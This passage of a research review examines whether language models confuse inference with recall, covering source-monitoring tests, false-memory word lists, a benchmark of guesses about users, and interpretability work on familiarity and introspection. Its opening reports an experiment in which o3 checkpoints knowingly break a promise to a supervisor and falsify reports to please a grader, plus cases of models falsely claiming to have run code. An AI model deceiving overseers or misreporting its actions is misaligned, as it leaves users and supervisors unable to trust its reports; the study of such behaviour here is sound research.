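In the main honesty task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, which it needs to finish its work. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the effect was also small for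 the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

On 14 coding tasks, the late checkpoint also followed the grader's preferences in programming style more than the early checkpoint did. When the documents instead set the leadership against users or EU law, the size of the effect changed little during training, so the late checkpoint didn't just become easier to influence in general.

In one transcript, the model planned to promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway. It wrote in its chain of thought, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The promise was a lie by any ordinary standard, because the model described it as false in its reasoning before making it.

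The same chain of thought also contains a source confusion, which Højmark and colleagues weren't testing for. The model quotes a document about the leadership's views and says it comes from "the scenario description earlier", but the conversation contained no such document. The model had learned about those views in training. So in a single answer, a model can mistake the source of one claim and knowingly make another that is false.

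Højmark and colleagues didn't test invented tool use. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and its checkpoints lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. The study makes deception a serious possible explanation for o3's claim about a laptop, but it doesn't show that o3 was lying.

It is also unclear what o3 would have gained by lying. An outcome reward that checks only a number gives no extra credit for claiming to have used a laptop. Preference training could reward the claim, though, because a judge who compares whole responses might prefer "I ran this and checked it" to an answer with no evidence. Another possibility is that o3 repeated what people who test large primes write, since they often run programs on laptops and describe doing so. It may have done this without representing the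 claim as true or false, in which case the claim would be neither a mistake about a source nor a calculated lie.

### Telling the explanations apart

A false statement about an action looks the same whether the model is confused, repeating a habit or deceiving the user. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change something that should affect one but not the others. The table gives the result expected under each explanation when the model has no code tool, or has one in only some of the conversations.

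| Experiment | Confusion | Habit | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier chain of thought before asking how the model got its answer | False accounts become rarer | Little change | Little change |
| Train the model to believe that graders reward admitting that no program ran | True and false claims of running code both become rarer | Little change | False claims become rarer, true ones remain |
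| Give a fresh copy the full transcript and tool list, and ask whether a program ran | Frequent mistakes | Mostly correct | Mostly correct |

An experimenter can restore the chain of thought on GPT-5.6 by changing one setting, then ask the same question with and without it. If false accounts are rarer with the chain of thought restored, the missing record was part of the cause.

The belief experiment would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to invented actions. It needs some conversations in which a program really ran, to help distinguish confusion from deception. If the grader penalizes false claims, a deceptive model that wants to please it could stop making them and still report real runs, while a confused model can only become more cautious, so it would start to deny real runs too.

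Questioning a fresh copy is the easiest of the three, but the result would be the hardest to interpret. A correct answer shows that the model can work out the truth when asked directly, but it may not have done so while talking to the user. Similarly, ChatGPT often recognised its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately.

The chain of thought is useful evidence mainly when it contains an admission, as with o1-preview's recipe or the broken promise. If it never mentions the missing tool, the model may be confused, or it may have known the tool was missing and acted on that without writing it down. The earlier experiment with planted thoughts showed that models often fail to acknowledge what influenced their answers, so a chain of thought with no admission doesn't rule out deception.

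## What happens when models take source-monitoring tests?

Researchers can rarely tell from an ordinary conversation whether a model has mistaken the origin of a claim or only misreported it, so they have given models tests like those psychologists use with people. In these tests, the experimenter controls where each item comes from.

### Supplied words and self-generated words

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Saurabh Ranjan, Konstantina Sokratous and Brian Odegaard closely followed the human experiments. They gave pairs of words to six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Half the pairs were complete, and the model copied the second word. The other half had a blank, which the model filled with a word of its own. The model then said whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal"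 (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

When the models judged each word immediately, they identified all of their own words correctly, but the blank was still in the context and revealed the answer. Supplied words caused more errors, mainly because the models sometimes miscopied them. The standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma miscopied them 63% of the time when it had to do everything in one reply. When the experimenters spread the steps over four turns, miscopying fell to 10%, but the model's accuracy in judging the source of correctly copied words also fell, from 100% to 54%.

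In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the test. They then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second word had come from. In half of the 4,800 conversations, the models got feedback on each answer. The last column below averages the other two.

| After a delay | Own words identified | Supplied words identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
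| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Much of the gap in the first row comes from a preference for answering "external", since a model that always gave that answer would identify every supplied word and none of its own. In 376 of 400 conversations without feedback, one version of Gemma called all of its own words external. People show the same preference in similar tests. Feedback removed the models' preference on average, but it didn't make their judgements more accurate overall.

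Ranjan and colleagues measured how well each model separated the two sources, regardless of which answer it preferred. On their scale, chance is 0 and a perfect score with five words of each kind is about 2.8. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01. Feedback raised its score to 2.28.

At the same time, a measure of how well Llama's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fell to 0.34, where 0.5 is chance, so Llama tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Yet among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without. Both can be true if a model is more confident about one kind of word but more accurate on the other. Accepting only its most confident answers would then mean keeping many of the wrong ones.

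Feedback had the opposite effect on the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma, whose discrimination score fell to −0.95. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the model had swapped the two labels, which would mean it still had information about the source. But the feedback could explain much of the low score. Each test had equal numbers of both kinds of word, so whichever answer had been right more often so far was less likely to be right next. A model that kept giving that answer would be right only about 35% of the time, without using the word pairs. Gemma's score corresponds to roughly 28% correct.

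Related words also affected models differently than people. People are prone to mistake a related word that came to mind easily for one they heard. In the models, relatedness mainly helped with copying, slightly reducing errors. The models also judged the source of related pairs a little more accurately. A 50-point increase on the 100-point relatedness scale would correspond to a rise in accuracy from about 57% to 64%. This is only a correlation, because the models rated relatedness themselves and nobody varied it on purpose.

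The experiments tested models on words in a conversation, where a model can look back at the blank. It has no similar record to check for facts stored in its weights. None of the experiments compared a model before and after reasoning training, so the results can't show whether such training makes source monitoring better or worse.

Even some of the errors after a delay may be due to missing text rather than poor judgement. The experimenters ran the models with their software's default context length. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would no longer have been available at the test.

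### False-memory word lists

Other researchers have given models word lists that make people remember a word that wasn't on them. The model reads lists such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" and then says whether particular words were on them, including the absent theme word, "sleep". De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models this way. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and two small open models.

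| Model | Absent theme words accepted | Other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |

De Langis and colleagues put the rate at which people accept theme words at about 70%. Only Gemma 2 9B came close to a human-like effect. Qwen2 7B accepted more theme words, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was answering "yes" too readily rather than forming false memories.

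Cao and colleagues consider GPT-4.1's result consistent with the human effect, but the gap between its two rates is only 6 points, compared with 63 points between theme words and weakly related words in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment. The two small models that Cao and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every theme word.

*The Price of Meaning* (2026) found no false recognition in language models and offers a plausible reason. The list is still in the context, so a model can do the test mostly by checking the list word by word, whereas people have to rely on memory.

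Results change when the literal list is unavailable. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tested an embedding model, which represents words as sets of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. A test word counted as remembered if its numbers were close enough to those of the words on a list. With the threshold just strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the system still accepted 14 of 24 theme words (58%).

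The paper compares this with a human rate of about 55%, but that was Roediger and McDermott's figure for recall. Their recognition test, which is closer to this one, gave 76%, so the similarity to people is weaker than it appears. The result does show that a memory that stores only meaning can't reliably distinguish listed words from related words that weren't listed. A model's weights don't contain a literal list either, so a better test of recall would be to train a model on the lists and then question it without them in the context.

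A literal record doesn't always prevent errors, though. Cao and colleagues also showed 980 pairings of invented objects and places to GPT-4.1, then tested it on those pairings and an equal number of false ones that recombined the same objects and places. The model accepted 17% of the false pairings when each object and place appeared in only one original pairing, and 53% when each appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the original pairings in both cases. The false acceptance rate also rose as the conversation grew longer, from 13% near the start of the test to 65% near the end.

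These false pairings resemble the Leeds guess more closely than the word lists do, because the model has encountered both the chemist and the city but connects them incorrectly.

*eMEM* (2026) adapts the word-list test for agents that move through rooms and store descriptions of what they see. An agent that has seen a sink, a fridge and a kettle might report a microwave that wasn't there. The tested agent scored 86.7 out of 100 over 60 trials, but the score combines results for real and absent objects, so it doesn't show how many errors were false memories.

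De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models on purpose. People have to answer these tests quickly, and the researchers thought it would be unfair to let a model deliberate. Their results don't show whether thinking first would reduce or increase false recognition.

### Guesses about a user

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests whether models distinguish what a user told them from their own guesses. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users, each of whom reveals three facts. One user is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over some coffee. Twelve models then completed six writing tasks for each user, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's home.

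A judging model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels:

- **Grounded:** the user said it.
- **Reasonable:** it follows from the facts in one common-sense step.
- **Stereotype:** it comes from assumptions about a group, such as that software engineers have modern apartments.
- **Fabricated:** nothing in the facts supports it.

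Over-inference, which includes both stereotyped and fabricated claims, ranged from 35% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A person who labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. The models over-inferred more about users who fitted a stereotype than about those who defied one (45% compared with 37%), so a familiar pattern may make them more likely to guess.

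Over-inference differs from source confusion. The labels depend on the evidence for a claim, not on whether the model presented it as something the user had said. A claim labeled reasonable is still an inference, and one labeled fabricated may be clearly introduced with "I imagine".

Each model also labelled the claims in its own responses. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13% of its claims as over-inference, although the judge gave it the highest rate of any model. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge labelled 43%. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models with lower self-labelled rates tended to have higher rates according to the judge.

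This correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which reported the lowest rates, and shrinks to −0.33 without them. The differences in self-reports may mostly reflect how each model distinguishes a reasonable inference from a stereotype, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model even if the true correlation is zero.

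Within a single model, the self-reports were more useful. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's self-reports could pick out its responses with more over-inference than its median. Scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, where 0.5 is chance. The paper describes this as ranking claims, but the test ranks whole responses. A model could do fairly well just by reporting more guesses whenever it had to describe a home, since that task produced the most. To show that models can identify their own guesses, the test would have to compare claims within the same response.

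The models made far fewer errors when the researchers gave them the three facts and asked directly for reasonable inferences. The judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the resulting claims as wrong. Lindsay and Johnson's eyewitnesses likewise made fewer errors when asked where an object had appeared. But the researchers requested only reasonable inferences, so the rate could also be low because the models left out anything doubtful. It doesn't show that the models recognised their inventions while writing a letter or a profile.

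A small pilot with two fictional users shows how guesses can turn into apparent knowledge over time. Each model updated a stored profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. In one case it kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Much of the growth was to be expected because the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless something contradicted them, but that instruction does not explain why GPT-5.5 kept an entry that a later message contradicted.

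### Do the writing tasks invite invention?

A user who asks for a dating profile may welcome some invention, because a profile limited to three facts would be dull. If MirageBench's tasks require invention, its high rates are weaker evidence about source monitoring. The tasks differ in how explicit the request for guesses is.

| Task | What the user asks for | Claims beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|
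| Home | What the model thinks the user's home looks like | 57.8% |
| Recommendation letter | A convincing letter for a new job | 48.2% |
| Stress | What the model thinks stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Weekend trip | A plan for a city new to the user | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | A short profile based on what the model knows | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | What the model would buy for $100, and why | 27.0% |

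The objection is strongest for the home description. Someone who asks a model what it thinks their home looks like is asking for a guess, and won't mistake the answer for something they said earlier. The recommendation letter has a different problem, because it needs achievements to be convincing and the three facts rarely contain any. Every prompt also told the model to be "specific and personalized", which discourages vague answers.

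The labelling rules raise the rates further. If a dating profile says the user hopes to meet someone, that counts as over-inference, even though asking for a dating profile implies it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their figures an upper bound for such tasks.

The dating profile is one of the better tasks for testing source monitoring, because the user limits it to what the model knows. Its over-inference rate is among the lowest, but still ranges from 23% to 38% across the models. Some of the over-inferred claims will be harmless genre phrases, but others could end up in a published profile as facts about a real person. The overall figure of 35% to 49% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models confuse guesses with knowledge. Repeating the tasks with permission to leave gaps or mark guesses would show how much of the invention comes from the prompt.

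### Asking models to label a claim's origin

Several other tests measure more directly whether models can identify the origin of a claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether they can tell first-hand reports from hearsay. In one test, a witness tells something to a second person, who tells a third, and so on for up to six steps. Some models labelled every step correctly. Others labelled hearsay as first-hand testimony, and GPT-4o-mini did this for 41 of 60 hearsay reports even when the prompt listed who had told whom.

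In another test, models answered questions using five web pages that all gave the same invented fact, such as the year a fictional town was founded. Every page ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented 96 of 100 such claims as established. GPT-5.5 did so for none and the reasoning model o3 for 5, and both still accepted nearly all claims that had independent evidence.

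GPT-4o seems to have recognised weak evidence but failed to report it. When Jiao and colleagues asked it directly how good the evidence was, it labelled 97 of 100 weak cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3. However, GPT-4o may have assessed the evidence only because it was asked directly. In either case, the pages were in the context, so the model didn't have to judge its own memory.

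*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models acknowledge outside information that influenced their answers. No leading model did so accurately for every type of information. When the developer's instructions contained an answer key that influenced the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attributions were 96% accurate, while GPT-5 never mentioned the key, though it had only eight such cases. When a user's suggestion influenced Gemini's answer, Gemini commented on the source of that answer only 8% of the time.

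*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) comes close to separating where a claim came from and whether it is true. It splits answers about neighbourhoods into single claims, then checks whether each could have come from a supplied document and whether it is correct. But it labels correct claims from outside the document as recall and unsupported ones as hallucination, so a lucky guess would count as recall. The labels also come from the researchers' scoring, not from the model that made the claim.

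*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) proposes a way to use such labels once they exist. A system records whether it inferred each claim and how confident it is in that claim. It withholds an inferred claim if its confidence is below 40% and hedges it otherwise. This would prevent the unhedged claim "Her birthplace is Leeds", but only if the system had already identified Leeds as an inference. According to the paper, the boundary between what a model has stored and what it infers is ambiguous.

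*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) gets closer to that boundary because it concerns words stored in the weights. When a model can't produce a word, it can report either that the word is on the tip of its tongue or that it doesn't know the word. The experimenters then check whether the model can recognise the word. If the reports are accurate, "tip of the tongue" should be more common for words the model recognises than for words it doesn't.

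When the question came right after the failed attempt, the models' tip-of-the-tongue reports hardly depended on whether they could recognise the word. The odds of such a report were only 1.06 times as high for words the model could recognise as for words it couldn't. A model that gave this report for 80% of the words it couldn't recognise would give it for about 81% of those it could. A listener can therefore learn almost nothing from the report about whether the word is in the model's memory, even though it sounds like a report about memory. However, the models only had to label words they had failed to produce, not say whether a fact they had just stated was recalled or inferred.

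## Do a model's internals carry a signal of recall or inference?

A model can report where a claim came from only if something in the network differs between recalling the claim and inferring it. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether this difference exists, so they have examined the training data and the network's internal activity.

### Which documents an answer depends on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents mattered most for a model's answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much more or less probable an answer would become if one document had counted for slightly more in training. A more direct test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but repeating this for millions of documents would take too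 much computation.

The researchers tested two sizes of Cohere's Command R model on 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For each answer, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on it and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
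|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics problems | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for the mathematics problems tended to show a method. Explanations of how to calculate the slope of a line, in code or in formulas, ranked among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced the others too, while most factual questions shared few influential documents with each other.

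The table probably overstates the contrast. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, and many may not have contained the answers to the mathematics problems. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for the 20 arithmetic problems, they found individual steps for 13 of them outside the top 500, but a complete answer for only one. The Leeds guess also differs from arithmetic because it relies on both a specific document about the chemist and a general pattern about where people study, so its influential documents might be a mixture of the two kinds.

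A model can't use this difference to monitor itself, because it has no access to its training documents while it answers. Influence rankings could help an experimenter work out where an answer came from, but ranking the full training data for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for a difference in the network's activity between recall and inference. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact or inferred it from the Swedish-sounding name. Earlier research had often treated any correct completion as recall. In one widely used set of 1,209 correct completions, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that probably relied on such shortcuts and 365 about facts that were probably too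 obscure for the model to have memorised.

"Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?" builds four sets of examples for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. The exact recall set contains correct answers about well-known subjects that stayed the same when the prompt was reworded and that no obvious shortcut would suggest. The shortcut set contains consistent answers about invented people, about whom the model can't have stored anything. The guesswork set contains answers that changed with the wording, and the fourth set contains ordinary text with no fact to complete.

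They then used causal tracing, which works like this:

1. Run the prompt and record the probability of the answer.
2. Scramble the model's representation of the name, which lowers that probability.
3. Restore the original activity at one point in the network and measure how much of the probability returns.

For exact recall, the middle layers at the end of the name stood out, which is where earlier studies had located the retrieval of stored facts. For shortcuts, no place stood out, and for guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. A small classifier trained on these measurements identified which of the four sets an example came from with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

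Another test prevented GPT-2 XL from using the name when it produced its answer. The answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but hardly changed for shortcuts.

Recall and inference therefore seem to differ inside these models, but the recall examples are about well-known subjects and the shortcut examples are all about invented people. The classifier could do well just by detecting famous names. The chemist would be a better test, because her name was in the model's training data but her birthplace was not. The measurements also come from damaging and repairing the network many times, which a model can't do to itself while answering.

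Recall and inference can also happen together. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The network first represents Texas, then Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was combining two stored facts. But a more direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. Whether "Austin" was recalled or inferred may have no single answer, even for someone who can see inside the network.

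### A familiar name without the fact

The best-studied internal signal shows whether a model recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found it with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a few active features from a large set. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a language.

They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then gave each feature a score

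$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Turquoise Submarine", which doesn't exist.

These features also affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused to answer almost all of them, and when they removed the feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama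 3.1. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so chat training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that already existed.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that trigger a "can't answer" response are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

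The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Whether it declined had depended on whether it recognised his name rather than whether it knew a paper he wrote. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it.

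This is a plausible explanation for the Leeds answer. The model has stored the chemist's name and her university, so her name is familiar and suppresses the refusal. The model then answers with Leeds, the city it associates with her. The familiarity signal is correct, because the model has stored some facts about her, but it can't show that her birthplace isn't among them. This would also help explain why the Llama model described earlier learned to refuse most questions that had led to baseless inventions, but few that had led to inventions based on real associations.

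A signal about the particular fact would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers. But these features concern whether an answer is true, so they might miss a lucky guess.

### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

An internal signal helps a model report accurately only if the model can use it in the report. A model could also report accurately without using one, for example by calling itself a language model because its training text said so. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore changed the internal state of Claude models and checked whether their reports changed with it.

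In concept injection, experimenters record the network's activity when a user asks about a word such as "bread" and subtract its average activity for other words. They use the difference as a representation of bread, which they can add to the network's activity while it is doing something else. In the experiment closest to reality monitoring, the model reads an unrelated sentence and has to say which word comes to mind, but the experimenters fill in "bread" as its reply. They then ask the model whether it meant to say that or said it by accident.

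When asked about the word "bread" in their reply, models usually call it an accident. They do this less often if the experimenter injects "bread" into the network's activity from before the reply. In that case, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for thinking of it. Injecting "bread" later, while the model read the question about its reply, had no similar effect. The judgement therefore depends partly on activity from before the word appeared, as if the model compared the word with what it had been about to say.

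That is a real internal record of origin, although an experimenter can forge it. The record also exists to some extent without injection. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of inserted replies that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. But these tests measure whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's. They don't separate recall from guessing, because a recalled "Leeds" and a guessed "Leeds" are both the model's own words, and it would be right to say it meant either one.

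### Noticing something without knowing what

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses and Llama in 31.7%. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected.

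Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, they sometimes name the right concept only because the injection makes that word more likely to come up. The original prompt supplies the model's first reply, "Ok". When the experimenters replaced "Ok" with the concept word, the models improved more at naming the concept than at noticing the injection. That is what we'd expect if noticing and naming are separate processes.

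Some of the apparent detection is just a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Even at a layer where this was less of a problem, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked if it felt as if it had hands, and in 16% when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real at such layers, because Qwen answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts.

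They also found a signal of the injection that didn't reach the answer. In trials where a model answered that it had noticed nothing, they estimated what it would have answered if processing had stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but the late layers suppressed this signal. This looks like a reporting failure, since the network detected the injection but the answer didn't reflect it. The researchers had switched off Qwen's thinking, so the result doesn't show whether a chain of thought would help the signal reach the answer.

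A signal that might indicate something unusual about an answer, but not what, would be of limited use for source monitoring. To label the birthplace as a guess, a model must identify the birthplace, rather than the university, as the problem. Models also guess routinely but never encountered injections in training, so a mechanism that detects injections may not detect guesses.

### Carrying the one

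A model can describe a plausible method for reaching an answer even when it has no access to how it reached it. Anthropic researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation. One path in the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

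Claude's explanation of how it did the addition is an inference presented as recall. Claude probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation. The answer was right and the method it described would have worked, so a user would have no reason to suspect the explanation was wrong.

In a harder case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence of the calculation. Their tools capture only part of what the network does, so the calculation could have happened in the part they missed.

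### Does reasoning training make the signal stronger or weaker?

Post-training clearly affects what models report. None of the base models Lindsey tested could detect injected thoughts once false alarms were taken into account. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, likewise found that detection was strongest when the model responded as a trained assistant. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning training, because turning a base model into an assistant also involves much other training.

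The survey by Hu and colleagues suggests that reasoning training mostly changes how a model uses existing representations. It describes studies in which researchers could tell from particular layers whether an answer was correct, and others that found the internal basis for backtracking in models that had not yet learned to reason. If this also holds for familiarity, reasoning training may leave the familiarity signal in place but change how the model uses it. Yao and colleagues' uncertainty probe can't show whether this happens, because of the problems with its figures.

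Calibration gives indirect evidence, but the results conflict. In the table, a lower calibration error is better. Separation is how often a model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Study | Change | Questions | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after training for correct answers | Training task | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
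| | | Six other sets | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B chat model → R1-distilled version | TriviaQA | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| | | NonambigQA | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Yoon and colleagues | GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1-32B | TriviaQA | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| | | NonambigQA | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.72 |

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

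Damani and colleagues' figures are what we'd expect if their model always claimed to be certain. After training, it got 63.0% of the training task and 53.9% of the other questions right, so constant certainty would give calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46, which match the table. The error on the training task fell because the model answered more questions correctly, even though its confidence no longer helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

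As described earlier, the probability of the words in the answer still carried a usable signal. But a simple probe that Damani and colleagues trained on the model's final-layer activity mostly missed it, scoring only 0.55 at separating right answers from wrong ones on the training task.

In Yoon and colleagues' results, the distilled Qwen model became better calibrated mainly by being less confident overall. On TriviaQA, the chat model put more than 80% of its answers in two high confidence ranges, centred on 85% and 95%, while the distilled model used a wider range. The distilled model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the chat model did on that test. GLM-Z1 improved in both calibration and separation, which is better evidence that a reasoning model can have more useful information about its own answers.

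Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call slow thinking, such as considering alternatives and going back to check. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models' chains of thought went on, and got worse when the researchers removed the slow thinking. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of slow thinking.

The two studies may both be right, because they changed different things. Damani and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers, and asked it to state its confidence only after this training. Yoon and colleagues tested larger, finished models with long chains of thought, and told them to reason about their confidence before stating it. Some models rarely did so, and the researchers had to force them to. Rewarding correctness may therefore make models overconfident, while a long chain of thought may bring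 up reasons to doubt the answer. *RL-ARC* also reports that correctness rewards can severely damage calibration, and that existing remedies leave models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

An example from Yoon and colleagues shows why better calibration on average doesn't amount to source monitoring. A distilled model answers "Cleisthenes" to a history question and keeps that answer throughout its chain of thought. Its confidence falls when it considers Pericles and peaks after it writes, "I don't think I'm mixing up any details". Cleisthenes is correct, so the extra confidence improves its score. But the model hadn't looked anything up. After writing similar reassurances, gpt-oss-20b became "fairly sure" of the wrong year for John Mylopoulos.

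## How could a test show what reasoning training changed?

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions about little-known chemists. Their training text stated the answers to 100, and the models have to infer the other 100. Each model gets 90 of the stated answers and 60 of the others right. The first model marks which answers it inferred, while the second presents all 200 as recalled. Both have an accuracy of 75% and give false answers 25% of the time, so neither figure shows that the second model confuses inference with recall.

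Reasoning training can also change these figures for reasons unrelated to source monitoring. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for answering factual questions correctly without a chain of thought. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions that people had typed into Google rose from 30% to 46%. The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers too within 256 attempts. So the training mostly made stored facts easier to recall, and the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the models got better or worse at recognising when they are recalling an answer.

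Measuring source confusion requires knowing each claim's actual source and the source given in the model's output. Published tests provide only one of these, or provide both but only for text in the context. The test proposed below combines existing methods to get both for facts stored in the model's weights.

### Step 1: fix where each fact comes from

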